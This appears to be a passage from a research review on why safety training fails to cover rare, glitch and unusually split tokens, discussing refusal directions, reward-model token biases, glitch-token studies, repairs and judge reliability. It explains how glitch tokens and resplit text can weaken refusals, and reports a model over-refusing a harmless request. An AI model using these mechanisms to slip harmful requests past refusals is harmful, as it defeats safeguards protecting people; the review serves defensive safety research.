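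Variety in the requests seems to matter. *TRIDENT* (2025) compares another safety dataset with two less varied versions of it, one with the requests rewritten in simpler words and one with only requests that resembled each other. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave extremely harmful answers to 27% of requests, averaged over seven test sets. The rate fell to 19% after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples of either less varied version, and to 12% after fine-tuning on the original. Requests that resemble each other may also cover fewer topics, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

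### What fine-tuning changes

During safety training, as in pretraining, a token's row in the input embedding table gets a gradient only if the token occurs in the training text. A token that occurs only in a request still gives its row a gradient when the loss covers only the reply, because the model predicts the reply from the request. If the token is absent from the safety data, only weight decay can change its row, and fine-tuning is usually too short for that to matter. For example, at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, 5,000 steps shrink a row by only 0.5%.

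If a token doesn't appear in refusal or preference training, its vector keeps whatever meaning it had after pretraining and can't become associated with refusing. This is true whether the vector is useful, as for a common Swahili word, or useless, as for an under-trained token.

In the output table, by contrast, every row changes at every step. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured this difference by training small English-centred models further on 40 million tokens of Korean. In the five models with separate input and output tables, between 34.8% and 51.2% of the numbers in the input table never received an update, while every number in the output table received at least one.

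These output updates are surprisingly large. A token that the model already considers very unlikely gets a tiny gradient, but the usual training algorithm, Adam, rescales it:

$$\text{step} \approx \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where *m* is a running average of the gradient, *v* is a running average of its square, η is the learning rate and ε is a very small constant. If the gradient always points the same way, *m* and the square root of *v* have nearly the same size. The step is then close to η whether the gradient is a thousandth or a millionth.

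Han and colleagues prevented 31% to 51% of the damage that Korean training did to performance on other text by freezing the numbers in the output table with the smallest gradients. For two models trained on English instructions instead, freezing the entire table prevented less than 3%. Safety data are also mostly English, so this drift probably does little harm in safety training. It doesn't help either, because pushing down a token's output row teaches the model nothing about requests that contain the token.

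Models with a single table for input and output are an exception, because the drift also moves the vectors that the model reads. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that under certain conditions the rows of two unseen tokens get closer with every step of simple gradient descent:

$$\lVert w_j - w_i\rVert_{\text{new}} \le (1-\lambda\eta+\eta r^2 p)\,\lVert w_j - w_i\rVert_{\text{old}}$$

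Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, *r* is the greatest length of the vector the network passes to the output table, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives either token. Once the model fits its training data well, *p* is close to zero, the factor falls below 1 and the two rows converge. Experiments with a variant of Adam showed the same convergence.

Gemma 3, which has a single table, shows signs of this. In its 1-billion-parameter version, the 99 entries that Google left unused have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. Lazić and colleagues also compared this model before and after instruction tuning. The tokens that moved closer together were often HTML tags and symbols from non-Latin scripts, perhaps because these were rare in the tuning data. They could not check that explanation, and they doubt that the change noticeably weakens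 the model.

Many developers don't train the embeddings at all. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning, freezes each pretrained matrix *W* and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W* and a rank of 16, *A* and *B* together hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as *W*. Developers choose which matrices to correct and often leave out the embeddings. For instance, *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026), which adapts two Qwen3.5 models for a video assistant, applies LoRA only to the matrices inside the layers.

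Preference training may not change a model much, even when every parameter is free to change. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning updates only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. It also compared output tables before and after such training and found that they kept their main structure, including clusters of unwanted vocabulary from pretraining.

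### How refusal carries over to new input

Since the embeddings of absent tokens stay as they were, refusal can reach those tokens only through the layers that all input shares. A single matrix inside one layer shows how this works. The matrix turns an incoming vector *x* into *Wx*. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, one step of simple gradient descent changes the matrix to

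$$W' = W - \eta\,\delta x^{\top}$$

For a different vector *x′*, which did not occur in training, the output becomes

$$W'x' = Wx' - \eta\,\delta\,(x\cdot x')$$

The new vector gets the same push as the training example, scaled by how much the two vectors overlap. If they have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the new vector gets 90% of the push. At a similarity of 0.1 it gets 10%, and at right angles it gets none. These percentages don't carry over exactly to a full model, which has many such matrices and more complicated updates, but the effect of training on a new input still depends on how much it overlaps with the training examples.

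Beyond the first layer, *x* reflects the preceding tokens as well as the current one. Two requests can therefore share no tokens and still produce similar vectors in the middle of the network, for example if one is a translation of the other. In that case, refusal training in English can change how the model answers the translation. A token's absence from the safety data is not a problem if pretraining gave it a vector close to those of its synonyms. An under-trained token has no such neighbours, so the model has to rely on the rest of the request.

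### Mismatched generalization

In 2023 Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed that safety training fails on some inputs because it generalizes less widely than the model's abilities do. They called this mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains that a model learns to understand and write text from an enormous and varied body of data, so these abilities extend to many kinds of input. It learns safe behaviour from much less data and tends to overfit to the patterns there. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also described a separate cause of failure, competing objectives, in which a request makes being helpful conflict with being safe.

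Later work suggests that the amount of data is only part of the explanation. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. One experiment used a simulated quadcopter, and another used a language model agent that managed customer records. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher considerably less well. Safe behaviour may therefore be harder to generalize even when the training data are equally good, perhaps because what counts as safe depends more on the details of the task.

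Other results are more encouraging. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models to respect limits on what they were authorized to do. The models also broke the limits less often on new tasks, including tasks that worded the limits differently or used different objects, documents and tools. Training with one overall allowance even helped them respect separate allowances for individual accounts.

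These two studies concern agents that follow rules while carrying out tasks, and neither tested rare tokens or scripts. They show that safety training can carry over to input it didn't include, but sometimes doesn't. The mismatched generalization hypothesis doesn't predict which will happen for a given input. If researchers call an input "outside the reach of safety training" only after the model has failed on it, they have described the failure without explaining it. A better test is to measure something inside the model that should predict refusal and check whether it does.

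### Refusal as a score and a threshold

Researchers have found a candidate for that measurement. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a vector of activations, the intermediate numbers that the next layer works on. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, take the activations *h* at the last token of each request and average them separately over a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the harmfulness direction:

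$$v = \frac{\mu_{H}-\mu_{N}}{\lVert \mu_{H}-\mu_{N}\rVert} \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

The harmfulness score *s* measures how far a request lies along this direction. In the simplest account of refusal, the model declines a request if the score reaches a threshold τ and answers it otherwise.

In a toy example with only two activations, suppose harmful requests average (5, 3) and harmless ones (1, 0). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful request scores 5.8 and the average harmless one 0.8, so a threshold halfway between them would be 3.3. Now suppose that for an unfamiliar kind of input, harmful requests average (2.5, 1) and harmless ones (−1, 0). They score 2.6 and −0.8. The two groups are still well apart, but both averages are below 3.3, so the model would answer most of the harmful requests too.

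A model can fail to refuse a harmful request for two reasons. It may not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case both get similar scores. Or it may distinguish them but score both too low to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the second reason explains many failures in low-resource languages, where the direction usually still separates harmful from harmless requests. Lowering the refusal threshold might be enough to fix these failures, but a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of request has to learn to do so.

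The direction causally affects refusal. When Aziz and colleagues removed it from the activations of three open models, the refusal rate for harmful requests in widely used languages fell below 15%, and nearly to zero in one model. Adding it made the models refuse more often. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had earlier reported the same two effects with a direction found in the same way.

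That earlier study also scored refusal at the model's output. It added up the probability *P* that the reply begins with a token typical of refusals, such as "I" for one of Google's Gemma models, and converted this to log-odds:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A score of zero means a 50% probability of refusal. The study dropped harmful requests that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above zero from its test data. Its evidence for a single direction therefore comes from requests that the model already handled as intended.

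The threshold is also a simplification, because refusal may become gradually more likely as the score rises. Aziz and colleagues chose the thresholds in their study themselves to sort requests. They found that some harmful requests still went unrefused after they added the direction. They also cite later work reporting that refusal depends on several directions, and that recognising harm and refusing are separate concepts inside the model.

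### Understood or not, covered or not

Whether a harmful request leads to harm depends on whether the model understands it and on whether safety training covers it.

| | Covered by safety training | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | The model declines. | The model gives real help. |
| **Not understood** | The model declines because of some surface feature. | The model writes nonsense or answers a different question. |

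When the model understands a harmful request and safety training covers it, the harmfulness score is high enough that the model declines, as intended.

A model can also decline a request that it hasn't understood, for instance because one word resembles those in its refusal examples. This looks safe in a test that contains only harmful requests, but it also causes over-refusal. Liu and colleagues give the example of a small Llama model that refused to help a student who wanted to "smash" an exam. A test therefore also needs harmless requests of the same unfamiliar kind, to show whether the model distinguishes them from harmful ones.

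If safety training doesn't cover a request and the model doesn't understand it either, the answer is usually useless. Lazić and colleagues observed this in small models that they trained to solve logic puzzles. When they replaced some of the symbols with tokens the models had never seen, the standard model ignored the new token or substituted a familiar one, and so reasoned about a different puzzle. Similarly, in the earlier example, GPT-3 wrote about curry when asked about "TheNitrome". Such answers are a reliability problem, but they give little help to someone who wants to cause harm.

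The dangerous case is a request that the model can interpret but safety training doesn't cover. Requests in many human languages and most programming languages could fall into this group, if those languages were common enough in pretraining for the model to learn them but rare or absent in the safety data. Severely under-trained tokens don't fall into this group, because the model hasn't learned to interpret them.

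When an otherwise plain sentence contains one unreadable token, the model can still read the rest of the sentence and may guess what the token means. In the tests for *GlitchPatch*, three unrepaired models gave unsafe answers to an average of 23.4% of harmful prompts that contained a glitch token, so these tokens don't always lead to nonsense.

The same request can also become riskier as models improve. A weak model may respond to a harmful request in a rare language with gibberish, which looks harmless in a test. If a stronger successor is trained on more text in that language but the same safety data, it may give a useful answer. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore reassuring only if the model also does well on harmless tasks in that language.

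### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Preference training has to generalize to unfamiliar answers as well as unfamiliar requests. Reward models make this easy to examine because they can score any answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That made about 256,000 answers for each Gemma model and 128,000 for each Llama model, including code fragments, emoji and control tokens.

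In every model, most tokens got low scores and a few scored far above the rest. The order varied a lot, even between models from the same developer. One developer's Gemma model ranked "LOVE" near the top and put violent words and slurs at the bottom. Its Llama model ranked "freedom" near the top instead, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Both models also ranked some words for minority groups very low. Christian and colleagues think this is because such words often appear in the rejected answers of preference data, so the model learns to give the word itself a low score.

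The smaller Gemma reward model seems to penalise meaningless programming tokens in general. When Christian and colleagues searched for the longer answers it scored lowest, strings of these tokens scored very low whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. The low score for a code fragment on this question may still be correct, since the fragment is a poor answer.

They also tested whether reward models favour common words. The table shows how many of the ten models scored more frequent words significantly higher.

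| Question | Frequency alone | After allowing for positive or negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues see a bias towards familiar words that sentiment can't explain. Their results support this well for "worst", but for "best" the effect disappears in most models once sentiment is taken into account. The word frequencies also come from written and spoken English and don't measure how often each token occurred in training, so the result doesn't establish that under-trained tokens get lower scores.

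Single-token answers also don't show how preference training affects refusals. A refusal is at least a sentence long, and in this test the unusual token is in the answer, while the request is always the same harmless question. A reward model could rank every rare token sensibly in this test and still fail to prefer a refusal when a harmful request contains a rare token.

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the scores for unfamiliar tokens come from pretraining. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions still favoured words about achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave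 these words before any preference training, and the difference was hard to remove with more preference data.

The follow-up also found a pitfall in measuring preferences without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability as its reward, and the same measure can compare any two models. For rare tokens, this number can be large but meaningless. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and another one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although both models would almost never write the token. A rise from 10% to 20% has a log-ratio of only 0.7. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the rare token a score of about 0.000000003 and the common one a score of 0.1.

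## What under-trained tokens do to refusals

Two studies have measured how often models give unsafe answers when a harmful request contains a glitch token. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported an average unsafe rate of 96.36%. Two months later, *GlitchPatch* reported an average of 23.4%.

Both teams then repaired the tokens and tested again. The August study used GlitchEdit, which edits the embeddings of faulty tokens, and the unsafe rate fell to 2.87%. The October study used GlitchPatch, which replaces a faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string, and the rate fell to 6.1%.

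The August study also found that the effect carried over to other model families, models with different tokenizers, commercial products and moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. The researchers told nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their findings.

These studies aren't independent evidence. *GlitchPatch* shares five of its six authors with *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, and the October test uses the same procedure as the August one. Both studies also rely on GlitchQuiz, so they select tokens by how the model handles them, not by how rare they were in training.

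### The same requests before and after repair

For the October test, Tang and colleagues gave each of three models 1,000 harmful requests. Each request contained a glitch token drawn at random from those they had found in that model's vocabulary. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether the answers were unsafe. The researchers then repeated the test with GlitchPatch, GlitchEdit and two other repairs that work inside the model.

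The table gives the percentage of requests that led to an unsafe answer. The last column is the share of glitch tokens that passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks after the repair, averaged over the three models.

| Repair | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.1-70B | Mean | Tokens fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 22.1 | 17.3 | 23.4 | – |
| GlitchProber | 28.3 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 26% |
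| GlitchCleaner | 21.4 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 73% |
| GlitchEdit | 12.7 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 60% |
| GlitchPatch | 9.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 87% |

The GlitchPatch row is the most informative because this repair changes only the token numbers that the model receives and leaves the text of the request unchanged. If a strange string were enough to weaken refusals by itself, the repaired requests would have led to just as many unsafe answers. The researchers also chose the replacement tokens by how well the model could repeat, spell and count them, not by whether it refused. The drop from 23.4% to 6.1% is therefore good evidence that how a string is tokenized can affect refusal.

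Some of the remaining 6.1% probably comes from tokens that GlitchPatch could not fix. If those tokens are as likely to cause unsafe answers as the rest, then

$$r_{\text{after}} = f\,b + (1-f)\,r_{\text{before}}$$

where *r* is the unsafe rate, *f* is the share of tokens fixed and *b* is the unsafe rate for requests whose token was fixed. For Mistral, *f* is 0.815, and solving for *b* gives about 4%. The same calculation gives about 2% for Qwen and 3% for Llama.

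These are only rough guesses at how often the models would answer the plain requests, because the test didn't include them. An unusual string could make a model more or less likely to refuse, even if the model processes the string correctly. To find out, researchers would need to run the same requests with nothing added, and again with a rare string that the model handles correctly. GlitchPatch also turns one token into several, which might affect refusal by itself. Researchers could check this by splitting tokens that the model already handles well in the same way.

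The test also had no harmless requests, so a repair that made a model refuse everything would get a perfect score in the table. GlitchPatch seems unlikely to have done this, since it barely changed the models' scores on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks aren't designed to detect over-refusal.

GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left nearly twice as many unsafe answers. This suggests that failing to read the token is not the whole problem. Tang and colleagues describe GlitchEdit as targeting unsafe behaviour directly, which may explain its better result. Either way, a model's ability to repeat and spell a token is a poor guide to whether it will refuse a request containing that token.

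### Harmful help or nonsense

The share of answers rated unsafe doesn't show whether the model gave real help or wrote gibberish. *GlitchPatch* cites Li and colleagues' 2024 study for a link between glitch tokens and unsafe output, but Li and colleagues classified answers to simple tasks, such as repeating a token, not answers to harmful requests.

Researchers disagree on how to score nonsensical answers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. *AfriGuard* (2026), which concerns refusals in African languages, does not treat an answer as evidence of safe behaviour if it avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off topic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has separate labels for gibberish and for gibberish mixed with harmful content, and it counts an answer to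 a harmful request as safe only if the answer contains an explicit refusal.

The measured unsafe rate can depend on how an evaluation scores responses that are neither refusals nor harmful. Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests with 70 refusals, 10 harmful answers, 15 strings of random symbols and 5 harmless answers about the wrong subject. The unsafe rate is 10% if only the harmful answers count as unsafe, but 30% if everything except a refusal does.

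The labels in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) avoid this problem. Its judge has four options:

- harmful compliance, where the model recovered the harmful intent and gave usable help
- a safe response, where it understood the intent and handled it without harm
- comprehension failure, where there is positive evidence that it misunderstood
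- indeterminate, for answers that are empty, corrupt or full of random symbols

In the example, these labels would give 10 harmful answers, 70 safe ones, 5 comprehension failures and 15 indeterminate answers. A reader could then see how often the model helped and how often it broke down.

*GlitchPatch* reports a single unsafe rate and doesn't print the judge's instructions for the safety test, so there could be nonsense among the 23.4% of answers counted as unsafe or among those counted as safe. Another test in the study suggests that most of the answers were at least coherent. For 500 repairable glitch tokens per model, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Terra write a sentence containing the token and a question about the sentence's other words. The same three models answered 89.4% of these questions correctly without repair, and GlitchPatch made almost no difference to that rate.

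Models did much worse when the question depended on the token itself. In another test, on five models, only 43.7% of answers about something with a glitch token in its name were relevant. So a glitch token seems to obscure only a small part of the text, and a harmful request containing one usually remains understandable.

This makes the loss of refusals harder to explain. The token's odd vector may lower the request's score along the harmfulness direction to below the threshold for refusal. Researchers could check this by comparing the same request's score before and after repair.

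Some tokens do cause a complete breakdown. *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, from the software project vauban, found 22 anomalous tokens in a small test of two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. All 22 led to incoherent text in a mix of languages.

In the October test, the researchers stopped every answer after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. That is enough to show whether a model begins to comply, but usually not whether it would have given complete and correct instructions. It also doesn't show whether a model that began to comply would have refused after the cutoff.

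### How far to trust the judge

On 100 randomly chosen answers, GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time. The 7% disagreement is larger than the 6.1% unsafe rate after repair, so that low rate is quite uncertain. The difference between the two conditions is more robust. Let *p* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the chance that the judge flags an unsafe answer and *m* the chance that it flags a safe one by mistake. The measured rate is

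$$q = s\,p + m\,(1-p)$$

and the difference between the two conditions is

$$q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}} = (s-m)\,(p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}})$$

A judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes in both conditions understates the repair's effect, because *s* − *m* is less than 1. For example, if *s* is 0.90 and *m* is 0.05, the true rates would be 21.6% before repair and 1.3% after, a drop of about 20 points instead of the measured 17.

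The judge's mistakes may differ between the two conditions, though. If unrepaired tokens cause more nonsense and the judge labels some of it unsafe, part of the drop is spurious. A check on 100 answers is too small to rule this out.

A different judge might also give a different rate. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges from different model families. They measured very similar rates of over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were harmful. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, also found that judges disagreed a lot about the same answers. The judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

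### Why 96% and 23% are so far apart

An obvious explanation for the gap is that the August study used tokens with worse faults. The October study drew its tokens at random, including many with mild faults, such as the 29% of Mistral's glitch tokens that failed only the length task.

The published counts allow a rough test of this idea. Tokens that failed the repetition task make up 49% of Mistral's glitch tokens. If every unsafe answer in October came from them, their unsafe rate would be 30.9% divided by 0.49, or about 63%. The table shows the highest possible rates under this assumption and a milder one.

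| Tokens assumed to cause all unsafe answers | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All glitch tokens (as measured) | 31% | 22% | 17% |
| Those that fail repetition or spelling | 44% | 27% | 20% |
| Those that fail repetition | 63% | 39% | 27% |

All three models fall well short of 96% even under the most generous assumption, so restricting the test to tokens that fail harder tasks would not close the gap, at least for these models.

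The August and October figures could differ because the August tokens were chosen for their effect on refusals. If about 22% of glitch tokens led to unsafe answers 96% of the time and the rest only 3%, a random sample would average 23%, while a test limited to the harmful 22% would give 96%. Both studies could then be right, but the August figure would describe the worst tokens and the October figure would describe the average across glitch tokens.

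Both studies also tested GlitchEdit. In the August study, it left an unsafe rate of only 2.87%, so if unrepaired tokens stayed as dangerous as before, it failed on at most about 3% of the tokens. The October study found that it failed on 40% of the tokens in its test. The October tokens were therefore probably harder to repair, unless the researchers applied GlitchEdit differently the second time.

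Differences in the models, the requests or the scoring could also contribute. A judge that counts every answer without a clear refusal as unsafe would raise the rate, especially if some tokens make the model produce nonsense. For now, 23.4% is the better estimate of the rate for a randomly chosen glitch token, although it comes from only three models.

The effect also transfers between tokenizers, which badly trained vectors may not fully explain. Each such vector belongs to one entry in one model's vocabulary. A model with a different tokenizer will often split the same string into several ordinary tokens, so it has no faulty vector for that string. Some transfer is still to be expected, because developers borrow vocabularies from each other and similar web text produces similar entries. But if a string also weakens refusals in models that split it into well-trained tokens, the string itself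 must contribute to the effect. That would be hard to reconcile with the October result, where the same string did far less harm when the model received it as different tokens. Sorting the transfer results by whether the second model has the string as a single token would help to settle this.

### How many of these tokens are under-trained

Very few of the tokens in the October test can have been severely under-trained. Even if all 53 under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Mistral 7B are among its 6,240 glitch tokens, a random draw of 1,000 would include only eight or nine of them. Severely under-trained tokens could therefore account for less than 3% of Mistral's 309 unsafe answers. Land and Bartolo's method misses some cases, and many of the other tokens may be fairly rare, but most of the effect must come from tokens that the model has seen often enough to pass their test.

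Some tokens may have failed GlitchQuiz because of safety training. Li and colleagues worded their own tests to stop refusals from counting as failures, but GlitchQuiz only instructs the model to repeat a string, so a refusal to repeat an obscene one would count as a failure. Vocabularies do contain obscene strings, including the phrases from pornography sites that Finke found in OpenAI's.

A better test of under-training would start from counts of how often each token appears in the training data, such as those for OLMo v1.7. Researchers could put tokens of every frequency into the same harmful and harmless requests, give them to a safety-trained version of the model, and see whether refusals become less reliable as the tokens get rarer. They could also compare equally rare tokens that the model handles well and badly, to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of misreading.

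## The same text split into different tokens

Besides its canonical tokenization, a text usually has a vast number of non-canonical ones, which models almost never see in training.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution" and a vocabulary that contains every letter plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization is the whole word. In any other tokenization, "re" and "ol" each take one or two tokens, "ution" takes one or five, and "v" is always its own token. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 non-canonical tokenizations. They average seven tokens each, so a random choice usually breaks the word into small pieces.

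For longer texts, let *N(i)* be the number of ways to tokenize the part that starts at position *i*. Then

$$N(i) = \sum_{t} N(i+|t|)$$

where the sum runs over every token *t* that matches the text at that position, and |*t*| is the token's length. At the end of the text, *N* is 1. The counts for separate words multiply, so 20 words with nine tokenizations each have 9²⁰ between them, or about 12 quintillion.

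The number of valid ways to tokenize a text depends heavily on the tokenizer. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that a typical Gujarati sentence has around 10⁶⁰ valid tokenizations in Gemma 3 but only about 13 in Qwen3, whose tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters. They also point out that developers can introduce unfamiliar splits unintentionally if they prune or replace a tokenizer after pretraining, because the model then receives familiar text in new pieces.

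### How well English survives

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model the same text split into its usual tokens, then into random finer tokens, then into one token per character. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
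| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages overstate how much performance a model keeps on multiple-choice tests, because a model that understood nothing would still score points by guessing. On a set of easy science questions with four options, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 48.4%, keeping 57% of its score. But guessing gives 25%, and OLMo 2 kept only 23 of the 60 points it originally had above that level.

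Some unusual splits improved performance. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting text into single characters raised its accuracy at identifying what a piece of code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. Llama had no extra training for either task, so it can evidently combine familiar tokens in new ways.

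One explanation that Zheng and colleagues cite is that this skill already helps a model predict ordinary text. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" as one token but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no tokens, so a model can connect them more easily if it learns how its tokens are spelled.

### What instruction tuning adds

Models that have only been pretrained handle unusual splits much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 instructions split into single characters, the models wrote garbled text with words such as "haviin". At most 32% of their words appeared on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

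To find out which part of fine-tuning mattered, the researchers trained a small Llama model in several ways. After normal fine-tuning, 79% of the words in its answers were on the list. That fell to 7% when they removed the markers between request and answer, and to 18% when they kept the markers but trained the model to continue a passage instead of answering a request. The model apparently needs to learn that the request and the answer are separate turns in a conversation.

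Two further tests suggest why. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a resplit word 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing one resplit word and one misspelled word, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to guessing. Both versions can therefore read resplit words but struggle to tell them from misspelled ones. A base model continues text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent mistakes, while a tuned model answers in its own normal style. On this account, instruction tuning mostly changes how the model writes, and pretraining had already taught it to read resplit text.

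If that is right, a resplit harmful request looks to the model like a badly misspelled one that it can still understand. Whether the model refuses may depend on how well its safety training covers misspelled text. Ghosh and Jyothi cite evidence that resplitting can weaken refusal, though so far only in English.

### Larger losses in other languages

English is a favourable case because tokenizers usually keep its words whole. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. They sampled at random from all valid splits and averaged results over five draws. The table shows the average relative drop in score.

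| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The same Llama model lost about 12% in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, about half its loss across 27 languages. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

Resplitting tended to reduce accuracy more where the canonical tokenization already used more tokens per word. For four languages, Ghosh and Jyothi used the number of tokens per word to predict whether a model would answer a resplit science question correctly, controlling for whether it had answered the ordinary version correctly. Each additional token per word multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.33 in English and 0.38 in Chinese. The effect was much weaker in Basque and Italian, where the factor was about 0.87.

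These figures compare questions within a language. The pattern can't extend to every language, because text already split into tiny pieces can't be split much further. In Telugu, random splits lowered Qwen3's score on the science questions only from 42.7% to 41.0%. Gemma 3 normally splits Telugu into larger pieces, and its score fell from 44.8% to 40.3%. Ghosh and Jyothi left Telugu and eight similar languages out of their main results for this reason.

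Resplitting a text also increases its token count, which could itself hurt performance. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this by repeating the science questions with splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Qwen3's average accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.5%, a relative drop of 3.6%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary random splits. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points in English but by 7.8 in Hungarian. They conclude that the gap largely persists, which seems too strong for an effect less than half as large. But these milder splits also change fewer tokens, so the test can't show how much of the remaining loss comes from length.

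Larger models did somewhat better. On mathematics problems, the relative drop shrank from 21.1% in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 16.2% in the 14-billion-parameter version. Neither study tested a larger model, and today's leading models may do better still.

Resplitting also changes a model's internal activations. Ghosh and Jyothi matched sentences to their translations by comparing the activations at each sentence's last token, and this matching made more mistakes for all three models when the text was resplit. Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness score also uses activations at the last token, so resplitting could shift it too.

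### Training on varied splits

If models struggle with unfamiliar splits because they have seen only one split of each word, an obvious remedy is to train them on more. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) did this for machine translation. At each step, the tokenizer ignores each available merge with probability *p*, usually 0.1, and applies the highest-ranked merge that is left. It stops when none is left. At *p* = 0 this is normal BPE, and at *p* = 1 it leaves single characters. With the toy tokenizer from the start of this report and *p* = 0.1, "lowest" would still become "low + est" about 81% of the time. The other 19% would be spread over the eight non-canonical tokenizations, such as "low + es + t".

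Provilkov and colleagues used the varied splits only in training and the canonical ones afterwards. Translation scores rose by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The gain was smaller with more training data, but on large datasets it grew when they added spelling mistakes to the input.

The method also gives some training to fragments left over from merges. Normal BPE merges a fragment such as "es" into longer tokens, while dropout sometimes leaves it on its own. The embeddings of rare tokens were separated from the rest in the standard translation model, but not in the model trained with dropout. Dropout can't help a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp" if its string never occurs in the training text.

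*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) splits tokens after the tokenizer has finished. It picks a token at random, replaces it with two vocabulary tokens that spell the same string, and repeats this a set number of times, by default once for every ten tokens. It needs only the vocabulary, so developers can use it on existing models. Sims and colleagues object that BPE-dropout can produce tokens outside a model's vocabulary. This is a problem only if developers have removed the intermediate fragments from the vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo found such fragments in every model they tested.

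A small English model pretrained with StochasTok soon learned to answer questions about the letters in words almost perfectly, while a model with ordinary pretraining did not. A model already pretrained for 30,000 steps got the same benefit from only 2,000 more steps with StochasTok. Sims and colleagues also gave two models the same unfinished sentence, split into tokens in six different ways. The StochasTok model completed five of the six versions with the same words, while the ordinary model gave six different continuations, some of them incoherent.

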